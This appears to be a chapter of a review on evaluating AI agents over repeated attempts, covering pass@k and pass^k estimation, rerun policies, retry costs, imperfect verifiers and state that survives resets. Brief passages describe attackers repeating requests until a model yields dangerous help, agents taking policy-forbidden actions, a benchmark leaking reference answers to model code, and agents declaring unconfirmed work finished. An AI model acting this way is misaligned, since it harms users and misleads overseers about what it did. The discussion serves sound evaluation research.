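An estimate of pass^k from few attempts can be far from the true value. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or 16.8 percent. The unbiased formula gives a pass^8 of C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2 percent, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience.

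The formula is correct, but with ten attempts it can return only four values. The table shows how often each value would occur if the true rate were 0.8, alongside the simpler estimate (c/n)⁸.

| Successes in ten attempts | How often | Unbiased pass^8 | (c/n)⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
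| Average over all outcomes | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimate averages the correct 16.8 percent, but only because occasional estimates of 100 percent offset many near zero. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points. The simpler estimate is exact when the agent succeeds eight times, but on average it is almost 12 percentage points too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain that raising the success rate to a high power magnifies lucky results more than unlucky ones.

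They also derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate. Choose two sets of k attempts at random from the same n, and let h(r) be the probability that they share exactly r attempts. Then

variance = Σ h(r) · (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), summed over r from 1 to k.

Any two sets of eight attempts drawn from the same ten have at least six attempts in common. The 45 possible sets therefore contain much the same evidence, so averaging over them adds little precision.

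Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate p between about 0.49 and 0.94, at the 95 percent confidence level, and so with a pass^8 anywhere from 0.003 to 0.63. More attempts narrow this range, but a single result can still change the estimate substantially. When Agarwal and colleagues ran a refund task 16 times for each of several simulated personalities, some sets of 16 runs had 14 successes and others had 15. The estimated pass^8 is 0.23 with 14 successes and 0.50 with 15.

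The phrase "eight users in a row" is also misleading because the formula concerns eight attempts at the same task, whereas eight real users would bring different tasks and different ways of asking. Agarwal and colleagues' results vary with the personality of the simulated user.

### More attempts are not more tasks

Repeated attempts can also cause double counting in the error bars. Milletarì and Kundu's framework, published in November 2026, separates two reasons why a benchmark average might differ from an agent's performance on the wider range of tasks the benchmark represents. The benchmark includes only some of those tasks, and each attempt is partly luck. With M tasks and n attempts at each,

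variance of the average = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(nM),

where τ² is the variance of the success rate between tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average luck within a task. More attempts shrink only the second term.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with randomly chosen success rates and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 0.48, with a correctly estimated standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 different tasks counted each task as new evidence 20 times and gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third as large.

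The effect is just as large in Thinkingbox. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.91 points for Claude Opus 5's mean success. Treating all 10,140 attempts as separate tasks would reduce it to 0.47 points. A single attempt at each of the 507 tasks would have given about 2.1 points, so the other 19 attempts per task hardly improved the estimate of how well the model does this kind of work in general. They were still needed to measure pass@20 and pass^20. An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate average should spread the same number of attempts over more tasks.

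When two agents are compared only on a fixed benchmark, the choice of tasks no longer matters and extra attempts do help. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much chance still affects scores by running three models ten times in each of four set-ups, or 60,000 task attempts in total. The score of one set-up could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of the ten runs an evaluator reported. Many papers announce improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

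Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the hardware and software can still change which word is chosen. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

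With the typical variation they found, an evaluator needs two runs per agent to reliably detect a true difference of 5 points, about nine for 2 points, and 36 for 1 point. These figures assume a conventional 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

### What a model can reach

Although pass@k can mislead, it is the right score when one success is enough and someone can recognize it. For example, a mathematician who uses a program to check proofs needs only one valid proof. A model developer may also want to know whether a model fails a task because it never finds a solution or because it finds one too rarely. Milletarì and Kundu note that further training might help in the second case, although pass@k does not predict or limit what a model can do after training.

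The case for pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is especially strong in safety testing. Someone trying to get dangerous help from a model can repeat a request until it works, and may be able to check the result. If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time, a single-attempt test makes the model look fairly safe, but the attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. A tester should choose k to match the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. These estimates assume independent attempts, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

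If success means that the model behaved safely, pass^k is the appropriate score. In Claw-Eval, an agent that takes a forbidden action, such as one that breaks a company policy, scores zero for that attempt. Pass@3 still counts the task as passed if the agent completes it properly in one attempt, even if it took forbidden actions in the other two. Under pass^3, a single violation fails the task.

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed later. If it fails 20 times out of 20, the estimated pass@k is zero for every k up to 20, but the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, ten further attempts would have a 78 percent chance of at least one success. Counting successful attacks can also overstate the number of faults to repair. If 50 successful attacks all use the same trick, they reveal only one weakness, though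 the count still helps show how dependable the trick is.

### Training on groups of attempts

Many methods for training language models, including GRPO, sample several attempts at each task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every correct attempt usually earns the full reward, even if it repeats another one.

Whether those copies are double-counted depends on the aim of training. If the aim is to succeed more often on a single attempt, a solution that appears four times should be credited four times, because each of those attempts would have satisfied a user. If the aim is to find new kinds of solution, the three repeats add nothing.

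Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B using GRPO with full rewards, making eight attempts at each task, on tasks outside the benchmark. The model's mean success on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training and found that it did better on 291 tasks, worse on 126 and the same on 90. The pass^k scores rose, but pass@5 and pass@20 showed no statistically significant change. Training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, but hardly increased the number of tasks it could solve.

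Full rewards for copies may not be the main reason. Pass@20 was already 89.3 percent before training, so there was limited room for improvement. Li and colleagues had also selected the training tasks by difficulty and left out those that the model seemed to solve less than 8 percent of the time, so it had little practice with tasks it could rarely solve. They did not train a comparison model with a reward for pass@k or for variety.

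A trainer who wants wider coverage could reward pass@k directly. If training raises a task's success rate p slightly, pass@k rises k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much, and pass^k rises kpᵏ⁻¹ times as much. These factors, listed in the table for k = 8, determine which tasks receive the most weight.

| Current success rate | Weight for mean success | Weight for pass@8 | Weight for pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.83 | 0.0000008 |
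| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.83 |

Training on pass@8 concentrates on tasks the model rarely solves. An attempt adds to the group's score only if the other seven fail, so a second success adds nothing, as with a reward given only once. But this does little to make the model reliable. At a success rate of 0.5, pass@8 is already 99.6 percent and can barely improve, although pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, is only 0.4 percent. Training on pass^8, by contrast, gives almost no weight to a task until the model can solve it fairly often.

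The simplest implementation of the pass@k reward gives all eight attempts a reward of 1 if any of them succeeds. If only one succeeds, the seven failures receive the same credit as the success. The average reward is correct, but the rewards within a group don't show which attempt deserved the credit. Crediting each attempt only with what it adds to the group's reward avoids this.

Another option is to divide one reward among similar solutions. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four copies of one correct solution, one different correct solution and three failures.

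| Rule | Each of the four copies | The different solution | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full reward, minus the group average of 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Shared reward | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared reward, minus the group average of 0.25 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

With full rewards, the four copies together receive four times as much encouragement as the different solution, so the common solution tends to become even more common. Training encourages only the different solution when rewards are shared. Song and colleagues' batch record has a similar purpose.

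Sharing credit can make training discourage a correct solution merely because it is common. If one of the three failures had instead been another new solution, the group average would have been 0.375, and each of the four copies would have scored 0.125 below it. A trainer can prevent this by giving correct attempts a minimum score of zero after subtracting the average, but doing so weakens the incentive for variety.

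Like a record of past rewards, sharing a reward among similar attempts requires a test for similarity. If the test is too literal, a model can collect several full rewards by rephrasing one solution, and if it is too broad, two different proofs of the same theorem have to share a reward. Sharing would have little point for many Thinkingbox tasks, since a customer who wants a refund gains nothing from an agent that knows a second way to issue it.

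## Which runs count: reruns, restarts and their cost

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that every attempt ends with a valid result, but machines crash and online services go down. An infrastructure failure is a fault outside the agent that spoils a run. It is weak evidence of the agent's ability, so most evaluators rerun the attempt. Each planned run still contributes only one score, but the average can be too high.

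### How replacing interrupted runs raises a score

Suppose half of an agent's attempts would succeed without interruption, and faults interrupt 10 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures. Failures may be interrupted more often because a struggling agent usually runs for longer. Out of 100 attempts, 45 successes and 35 failures reach the end. An evaluator who repeats each interrupted run until it yields a valid result will report a success rate of 45/80, or 56 percent, instead of 50 percent.

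In general, if p is the true success rate and faults interrupt a share a of successes and a share b of failures, the reported rate is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

This equals p when a = b, so even frequent faults cause no bias if they strike successes and failures equally often.

The 56 percent figure assumes that the agent has the same chance on every task. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, rerunning a task cannot change the result, so replacing interrupted runs gives the correct 50 percent. Dropping the interrupted runs still gives 56 percent, because more of the dropped runs come from tasks the agent never solves.

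| Success rate by task | Count interrupted runs as failures | Drop them | Replace them on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 45% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half | 45% | 56% | 52% |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 45% | 56% | 50% |

### Rules for deciding what to rerun

In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) give coding agents three attempts at every task. They rerun an attempt only if an infrastructure failure invalidated it, using the same task, model version and random seed, and they keep a record of every retry. If a task stays unavailable, they treat the evaluation as incomplete instead of removing the task from the average. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) test how agents respond to reports from helper agents. They plan 600 runs per agent in each of two settings and accept exactly one valid score per run. They never pick the best of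 several valid runs or rerun an attempt because it scored badly.

These rules stop an evaluator from rerunning disappointing results, but they do not remove the bias in the example, where the evaluator also accepted one valid score per planned run. An evaluator who records the interrupted runs can at least work out how large the bias could be. With 45 successes, 35 failures and 20 interrupted runs, between 45 and 65 percent of the original attempts would have succeeded had none been interrupted.

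Evaluators should look for faults in successful runs as well as failed ones, because a fault can turn a failure into a success. Zeng and colleagues checked 405 randomly chosen runs by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring on 96.6 percent of items. They traced every disagreement to an infrastructure failure, searched all their runs for the same kinds of fault, and reran the affected ones.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers software for running many agent benchmarks, separates faults by cause. A rate limit at the model provider leads to a rerun, but the run counts as a failure if the agent fills its context with unnecessary text or its solution causes a verifier timeout. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, separates faults by whether the model completed its reply. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026),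 a benchmark of questions about personal files, is more lenient with agents.

| Evaluation | Reruns | Counts as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Infrastructure failures | Invalid patches, refusals, agent timeouts |
| Zeng and colleagues | Documented infrastructure failures that prevent scoring | Wrong results, exhausted budgets |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Outages, rate limits, failed set-ups, broken verifiers | Agent timeouts, refusals, exceeded context limits |
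| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | Provider errors, timeouts, missing responses (or excludes them) | Malformed answers from completed calls |
| Yang and colleagues | Malformed or empty answers, tool failures, hard timeouts | Wrong answers |

A malformed answer is normally the agent's own failure, because the model received the question and finished its reply but did not follow the required format. Suppose one agent answers 60 percent of questions correctly, 30 percent wrongly and 10 percent in an unreadable form. Rerunning the unreadable answers until they are readable raises its score to 67 percent. It then ranks above an agent that gets 64 percent right and always gives a readable answer, although the second agent would serve users better.

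Empty answers and timeouts are harder to classify. An answer may be empty because the provider lost the reply or because the agent stopped without writing one. A timeout can come from a slow server or from an agent that keeps searching the same folder. Logs of completed calls and server delays would help an evaluator identify the cause, whereas rerunning every timeout gives slow agents extra chances.

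An evaluator can allow formatting errors without granting a new attempt. In *ToolMATH* (2026), a maths benchmark that requires tools, a malformed command produces an error message and the run continues under the same limits. The agent can correct its mistake, but the correction counts towards those limits.

Unequal retry rules can also distort comparisons between systems. *MathlibPR* (2026) tests whether AI systems can predict which proposed changes the maintainers of a formal mathematics library will accept. A plain language model that gives an unreadable answer gets up to two chances to repair it, guided by the error message, but a coding agent gets none. Part of any difference between their scores may therefore come from the retry rule.

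*LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, has separate retry rules for requests to the model, failed processes and the final answer. None of these retries adds another run to the results. Resending a request that never reached the model gives the agent no advantage, but a second attempt at writing the final answer might.

### Discarding a whole block of runs

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models…?*, tested several versions of a coding agent on the benchmark's 25 public games. If one run had an unrecoverable technical failure, Rodionov discarded the whole block of 25 runs and started it again.

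This was meant to avoid the bias described above. A struggling agent takes longer to play a game, so a service interruption, host failure or usage limit is more likely to stop it. Replacing only the interrupted runs could therefore discard mainly low-scoring ones. Rodionov's runs lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes on average, and the longest took more than 53 hours.

The rule works well when one fault interrupts many runs at once. Suppose each of 25 runs has a 50 percent chance of success, and the machine restarts after ten have finished, eight of them successfully. If the evaluator keeps those ten and reruns the other 15, the expected score is (8 + 7.5)/25, or 62 percent. Rerunning all 25 gives an expected score of 50 percent. Rodionov used the rule once, after a host reboot interrupted a block before more than half its runs had finished.

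If faults occur independently in each run, however, discarding the whole block gives the same average as replacing individual runs. Either way, the evaluator counts only uninterrupted runs, which succeed 56 percent of the time in the earlier example. Discarding blocks would also be impractical there, because with faults in 20 percent of runs, only about one block in 265 would finish without a fault.

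Recovery within a run does more to limit this bias, because it keeps struggling runs in the results. In Rodionov's set-up, a supervisor program restarts the coding agent if it crashes or is inactive for more than 30 minutes. The game, the record of actions and the agent's files survive, so the agent continues from the same point without getting any actions back. It loses its conversation history, however, which could affect its play. Each run allows up to ten recoveries.

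*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an earlier study, labels interrupted runs as such and does not restart them, for the same reason. Their scores are more likely to be too low than too high, because the agent might have completed more levels if the run had continued.

### Restarting a level in ARC-AGI-3

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can also restart a level itself. Its score for a completed level is

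(human baseline actions / agent's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, any command that affects the game state counts as an action. The rules exempt "retries" only as internal operations that leave the environment unchanged.

Rodionov counts the restart command, RESET, as an action and keeps earlier actions on the level in the total. *Tycho* (2026), which describes another agent for these games, specifies that every RESET counts except the one that opens a game. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions, and an agent loses after 30, resets, and then completes the level in 20. It has used 51 actions, so it scores (20/51)², or 15 percent. If only the successful try counted, it would score 100 percent. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games scored in a similar way, also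 includes failed attempts and resets in the human baseline.

Restarting the whole game would be a greater problem, because an agent could explore every level, start again and repeat the solutions in few actions. ARC Prize's programming interface allows this, since a RESET sent before any action on the current level restarts the entire game. ARC Prize's *Competition Mode* turns such commands into level resets and lets an agent open each game only once. It also averages the score over all games, so an agent cannot skip the hard ones. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* uses local software that allows full restarts, but treats a full restart as the end of the run when scoring.

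A failed try uses up actions and can also end the run. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, limits official leaderboard runs to five times the human number of actions on each level and ends the run when that limit is reached. The report describes the limit's effect on scores as negligible, since a level that takes five times the human number of actions earns only 4 percent.

Players must complete the levels in order, and later levels have more weight. Suppose an agent needs six times the human number of actions on the second of five levels and would match the human baseline on the others. It would score 87 percent without the action limit, but the limit keeps it from reaching levels three to five, so it scores 6.7 percent.

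### The price of another attempt

Even when all retries are counted openly, later ones usually help less. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) analyses a service that tries a task, checks the result and, after a failure, starts again from the original inputs with no information from the failed attempt. The service stops at the first success or after a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half. Its first attempts complete 50 percent of all the tasks. Retrying each failed task once raises completion to 59 percent, compared with 75 percent if the agent had a 50 percent chance on every task. The retries succeed only 18 percent of the time because the first attempts completed most of the easy tasks, and nine tenths of those left are hard.

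The table continues Huang's example to four attempts, with the cost of one attempt as the unit.

| Attempts allowed | Completed, mixed tasks | Average cost per completion | Cost of each added completion | Completed, equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 2.5 | 5.6 | 75% |
| 3 | 64% | 3.0 | 9.1 | 88% |
| 4 | 67% | 3.4 | 9.9 | 94% |

With equal tasks, every completion costs 2 units however many attempts the service allows. Huang proves that the average cost can never fall below its one-attempt level if attempts are independent, success rates stay fixed and every attempt costs the same. It stays at that level only if all tasks have the same success rate. For two attempts, the cost rises by a factor of

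1 + (variance of the success rate between tasks) / (share completed within two attempts),

which is 1 + 0.16/0.59, or 1.27, in the example.

Huang then applied the stopping rule to existing benchmark runs. For each task, the calculation takes the possible orders of the recorded attempts, stops each sequence at the first success, adds up the costs until then and averages the totals. The main example is an agent from the OpenHands project using GPT-5, with four runs on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

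| Attempts allowed | Completed | Spending per task | Average cost per completion | Cost of each added completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

About 95 percent of the fourth attempts were on tasks that the agent failed in all four recorded runs. If every task had been equally hard, four attempts would have completed 97 percent of them. Each completion added by the third attempt costs $6.96, although the average cost per completion over four attempts is only $1.32. If a repaired bug is worth $5, the service should therefore stop after two attempts.

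The $10.14 figure is less certain than the others because it depends on the roughly 30 tasks where exactly one of the four runs succeeded. A fourth attempt can't add a completion on any other task.

Four attempts also cost more per completion in Huang's other two datasets, though the increase was smaller than the 90 percent for OpenHands. It was 77 percent for a typical coding agent in the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, and 24 percent in τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The OpenHands and Bjarnason runs use the same 500 coding tasks, so they are not independent confirmation. The results do not cover retries that use feedback from earlier failures, which may succeed more often.

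*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), which tests models under memory limits on short Python problems, found better returns from a few retries. Four attempts gave the model Coder-7B 83 percent of the improvement that 50 attempts gave, and took only 1.35 times as long as one attempt. Eight attempts gave 93 percent and took 1.73 times as long as one. Time and computation are different measures of cost, because running attempts at the same time can shorten the wait without reducing computation by the same share.

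Cheap retries are also a useful baseline. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed that calling a model again when its program failed the example tests could match more elaborate coding agents at lower cost. An elaborate agent may score higher because it gets more tries, so a fair test gives the plain model the same retry budget.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

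Huang's service knows for certain when an attempt has succeeded. In practice, a set of tests may accept a faulty program. If an attempt is correct with probability p and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones, then the probability that an accepted answer is correct is

p / [p + (1 − p)f].

For a given task, the chance that an accepted answer is correct doesn't depend on how many attempts came before. At f = 0.1, an accepted answer is correct 99 percent of the time on the easy tasks in Huang's mixture but only 53 percent of the time on the hard ones. As the easy tasks leave the pool, a growing share of the answers accepted on retries is therefore wrong.

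| Attempts allowed | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Wrong share of newly accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 58.1% | 8.7% | 31% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 11.6% | 45% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 14.0% | 47% |
| No limit | 75.8% | 24.2% | |

*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that imperfect tests limit what repeated sampling can achieve. With a perfect verifier, repeated attempts would eventually solve every task. With an imperfect one, if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is barely worthwhile and the third does more harm than good, even if computing is free. The paper also found that weaker models produced more false positives on coding tasks, so extra attempts may not let a weak model catch up with a strong one.

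A benchmark can hide these errors by using the same verifier to select an answer and to grade it. In the example with four attempts, it would report 78 percent instead of 64 percent. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* describes a selector that uses only the visible tests and chooses among the attempts that pass all of them. If none does, it returns the attempt whose words had the highest average probability under the model. A separate set of hidden tests can then reveal wrong answers that passed the visible ones.

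Choosing the highest of several numerical scores causes a similar error. Suppose an agent's work is equally good in eight runs, but measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the eight scores will be about 7 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen run again and reporting only the new score removes this bias.

### Several short runs or one long one

An agent with eight hours for a task can make one long attempt or several short ones and keep the best. The better choice depends on how the agent's chance of success grows with the length of an attempt. The table compares three hypothetical agents, assuming independent attempts and a perfect verifier.

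| Agent | One 8-hour run | Four 2-hour runs | Eight 1-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often gets stuck: 30% solved after 1 hour, 32% after 2, 35% after 8 | 35% | 79% | 94% |
| Has the same chance in every hour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Needs time: 0% solved after 1 hour, 10% after 2, 60% after 8 | 60% | 34% | 0% |

Restarts help an agent that was trapped by an early mistake, because a new attempt may avoid it, but they erase the groundwork that another agent needs for a solution. An evaluator who divides the time in only one way may therefore rank the agents by how well that schedule suits them.

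RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the AI evaluation organization METR, compared agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning tasks and allowed the time to be split across several attempts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. These results are for 2024 models, but they show why a score should be reported with both the length of each run and the total time, so that the best of eight one-hour runs is counted as an eight-hour result.

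Some benchmarks count an agent's voluntary restarts against its budget. One agent design in *ToolMATH* can give up and return to the start of a problem, but the new attempt can use only what remains of the original budget.

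## Work that survives a reset

A reset gives an agent a fresh attempt only if nothing carries over from the previous one. A reset may restore the environment but keep the agent's files, or clear its conversation but keep its notes. The later attempt can then receive credit for work done before it began.

### What a reset can leave behind

Suppose a customer-service agent makes two attempts at refunding an order, and a program checks the shop's database after each.

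| What remains | How it can help the second attempt |
|---|---|
| State of the environment | The refund is already in the database, so the agent passes without issuing one |
| Files | A script that looks up the customer's orders is still in the agent's folder |
| Conversation | The agent can reread how it worked out the refund rule |
| Memory | A saved note gives the order number, although the conversation is gone |
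| The earlier verdict | The agent knows that a refund to the gift card was wrong, so it tries the bank card |

Leftover environment state affects a score most directly. For example, an agent might succeed half the time from a clean start, but once it makes a correct refund, that refund stays in the database through all later attempts.

| Score over five attempts | Clean resets | Refund remains |
|---|---|---|
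| Mean success | 50% | 81% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% |

The pass@5 score does not change, because it requires only one success. The other two scores count the same refund again at every later attempt. Leftover changes can also lower a score. Many failed Thinkingbox attempts, for example, made unintended changes that could spoil the next attempt if they stayed in the database.

An agent can do better on a retry even if it remembers only whether its earlier answers were right. On a question with four options, four independent random guesses include the right answer 68 percent of the time, but an agent that remembers which guesses were wrong is certain to find it by the fourth.

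### Checking for leftovers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for developers. One item requires a benchmark to clear all old data and state before a new task starts. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, only BIRD failed this check. BIRD tests whether an agent can turn a question into a database query. Its software doesn't open the database in read-only mode or restore it between runs, so a query that deletes rows could change the answers to later questions. The paper describes this as a risk and doesn't report any score that it changed. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench passes because it rebuilds its database for each run.

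KernelBench, in which models write programs for graphics processors, is a less clear case. The paper's main text uses it to illustrate the item on clearing state between runs, because correct results stayed in the processor's memory, where a model's program could read them. In the detailed assessment, KernelBench passes that item but fails the one on keeping agents away from the answers, because the reference program runs first in the same process as the model's. The results are left in memory during a single run, so a reset between runs would not remove them.

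### Retries that use feedback

Some agents keep information from a failed attempt on purpose. *Reflexion* (2023), an early example for language models, turns feedback on one episode into a written summary, such as a note about what went wrong, and adds it to the model's context in the next episode. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) expresses this as a formula in which each action depends on the current episode and on the reflections from earlier trials. Because later attempts depend on earlier ones, the usual pass@k estimator, which assumes independent attempts, does not apply.

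Let pᵢ be the chance that attempt i succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed and the agent has seen the feedback on them. The chance of success within k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

If feedback raises an agent's chance of success from 0.3 on the first attempt to 0.5 on the second and 0.6 on the third, the agent succeeds within three attempts 86 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for three independent attempts at 0.3. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the standard estimator gives a pass@1 of one third. This treats the attempts as interchangeable, even though the third relied on feedback from the first two. It is more informative to report the success rate within one, two and three attempts, here 30, 65 and 86 percent, along with the kind of feedback the agent received.

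Published figures often don't show what feedback prompted an agent's retries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *Reflexion* as a loop that retries after each failure, and then gives its result on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as "91% pass@1", against 67 percent for a baseline. The label is reasonable if the agent checks its drafts with tests it wrote itself and submits one program for grading, because the whole loop is then a single attempt by a slower agent. If the hidden tests used for grading prompted the retries, the figure would measure success within several attempts. The label doesn't show which tests prompted them.

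In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), the agent tests draft solutions on the worked examples that come with each puzzle and uses the feedback within the same episode. Every solver receives those examples, so checking drafts against them does not reveal the final verdict. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), an evaluator scores the agent's progress after each action, and a score of zero triggers a reflection. The agent keeps at most three reflections, which limits how much it can carry forward.

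### Declaring when memory ends

A test of learning from experience must let some state carry over between tasks. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies a reset unit, the stretch of work after which a learning method must lose all the state it has built up.

In one test, the agent may ask up to 20 questions about a mystery story before explaining what happened, and it then sees the official solution. It works through seven stories in a row before a reset. The same stories appear in other sequences, in different orders and languages, so notes carried from one sequence to another would contain the answers. In a test of computation, the agent may apply what it learns from a taught example to a new input for the same task, but not to other tasks. In a simulated vending business, its memory lasts for one run of up to a year. Results from methods that carry state beyond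 these limits are reported separately, and anyone reporting a result must disclose how much state the method carries and how many extra model calls it needed.

The story test also separates the value of experience from the agent's existing ability by comparing the agent's score on the seventh story with its score on the same story without the other six. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 24.5 out of 100 without the other six stories and 37.1 with them, the only clear gain among the five models tested.

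*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison for personal assistants. It clears the conversation between episodes but keeps memory and files, then reruns the later episodes without access to anything saved earlier. An assistant based on GLM-5.1 scored 0.71 with its saved material and 0.52 without it. Reporting only the higher score would hide how much of the result came from earlier work. The benchmark also checks the logs for evidence that the assistant saved and retrieved the right material, since a gain could have another cause.

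### A payment that may already have gone through

Retrying a single action can repeat its effect in the world. Suppose an agent submits a refund and receives the reply "processing". The refund may or may not have taken effect, so submitting it again could issue it twice.

| What the agent does next | Refund took effect | Refund did not take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always retries | Customer receives two refunds | Correct |
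| Never retries | Correct | Customer receives nothing |
| Checks, then decides | Correct | Correct |

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes twelve tasks in which an agent gets an ambiguous reply and must decide whether to retry. The tasks include booking a train, posting invoices and submitting a code change. Each task has two versions, one where the operation takes effect and one where it fails, and the agent sees exactly the same thing in both up to and including the ambiguous reply. An agent that always retries, or never does, cannot pass both versions. The agent can find out what happened, for example by listing the refunds on the order. A program scores the final state, so a second refund cannot count as a second success.

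Fifteen openly available models completed 67 of 180 runs in the world where the operation took effect and 14 of 180 in the world where it did not. When replies were clear, they completed 70 of 180. The two strongest models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with clear replies, but only 11 and 12 of 24 runs across the two worlds, about what a nearly faultless agent would achieve if it never checked whether the operation had taken effect.

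Agents received the ambiguous reply in 310 runs, and in 235 of these they neither checked the operation nor successfully repeated it. In most of those 235 runs, they still submitted their work as finished. They reached the goal in 52 of the 119 runs where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not. Duplicates were much rarer. Of the 157 runs in which the operation had taken effect despite the ambiguous reply, at most 17 could have contained a duplicate, because only 17 broke any rule about how to do the task.

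A benchmark with only the first world would have missed the more common mistake of treating an unconfirmed action as successful. Zhu and colleagues classified the follow-up actions after seeing the results, and ran each model only once per task and world. The models were small enough to run on one desktop or laptop, so larger ones may check more often.

### Removing the reset between tasks

People often use an assistant for one task after another in the same session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes performance by running existing benchmark tasks in long sessions, with the tasks and graders unchanged. It compared performance on each task with performance on the same task in a fresh session.

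GAIA2 simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and contacts, on which an agent searches for information or carries out instructions. In the persistent version, the agent works through up to 20 tasks while its conversation, memory, files and the state of the phone all carry over. The researchers ordered the tasks so that completing one correctly never makes a later one impossible, but the agent's mistakes remain. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent fixes up to 40 issues from one code repository. Its conversation and personal files carry over, but the repository is reset to the correct starting version for each issue, so an earlier repair cannot directly make a later test pass.

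The table gives mean success and the share of tasks solved in every run, with five runs on GAIA2 and three on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model and test | Mean, fresh | Mean, persistent | All runs, fresh | All runs, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GAIA2 Search | 87.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA2 Search | 90.2% | 92.1% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, GAIA2 Search | 81.3% | 76.0% | 58.8% | 42.5% |
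| Opus 4.6, GAIA2 Execution | 83.2% | 80.2% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA2 Execution | 70.9% | 68.2% | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, GAIA2 Execution | 70.1% | 63.8% | 38.9% | 30.5% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
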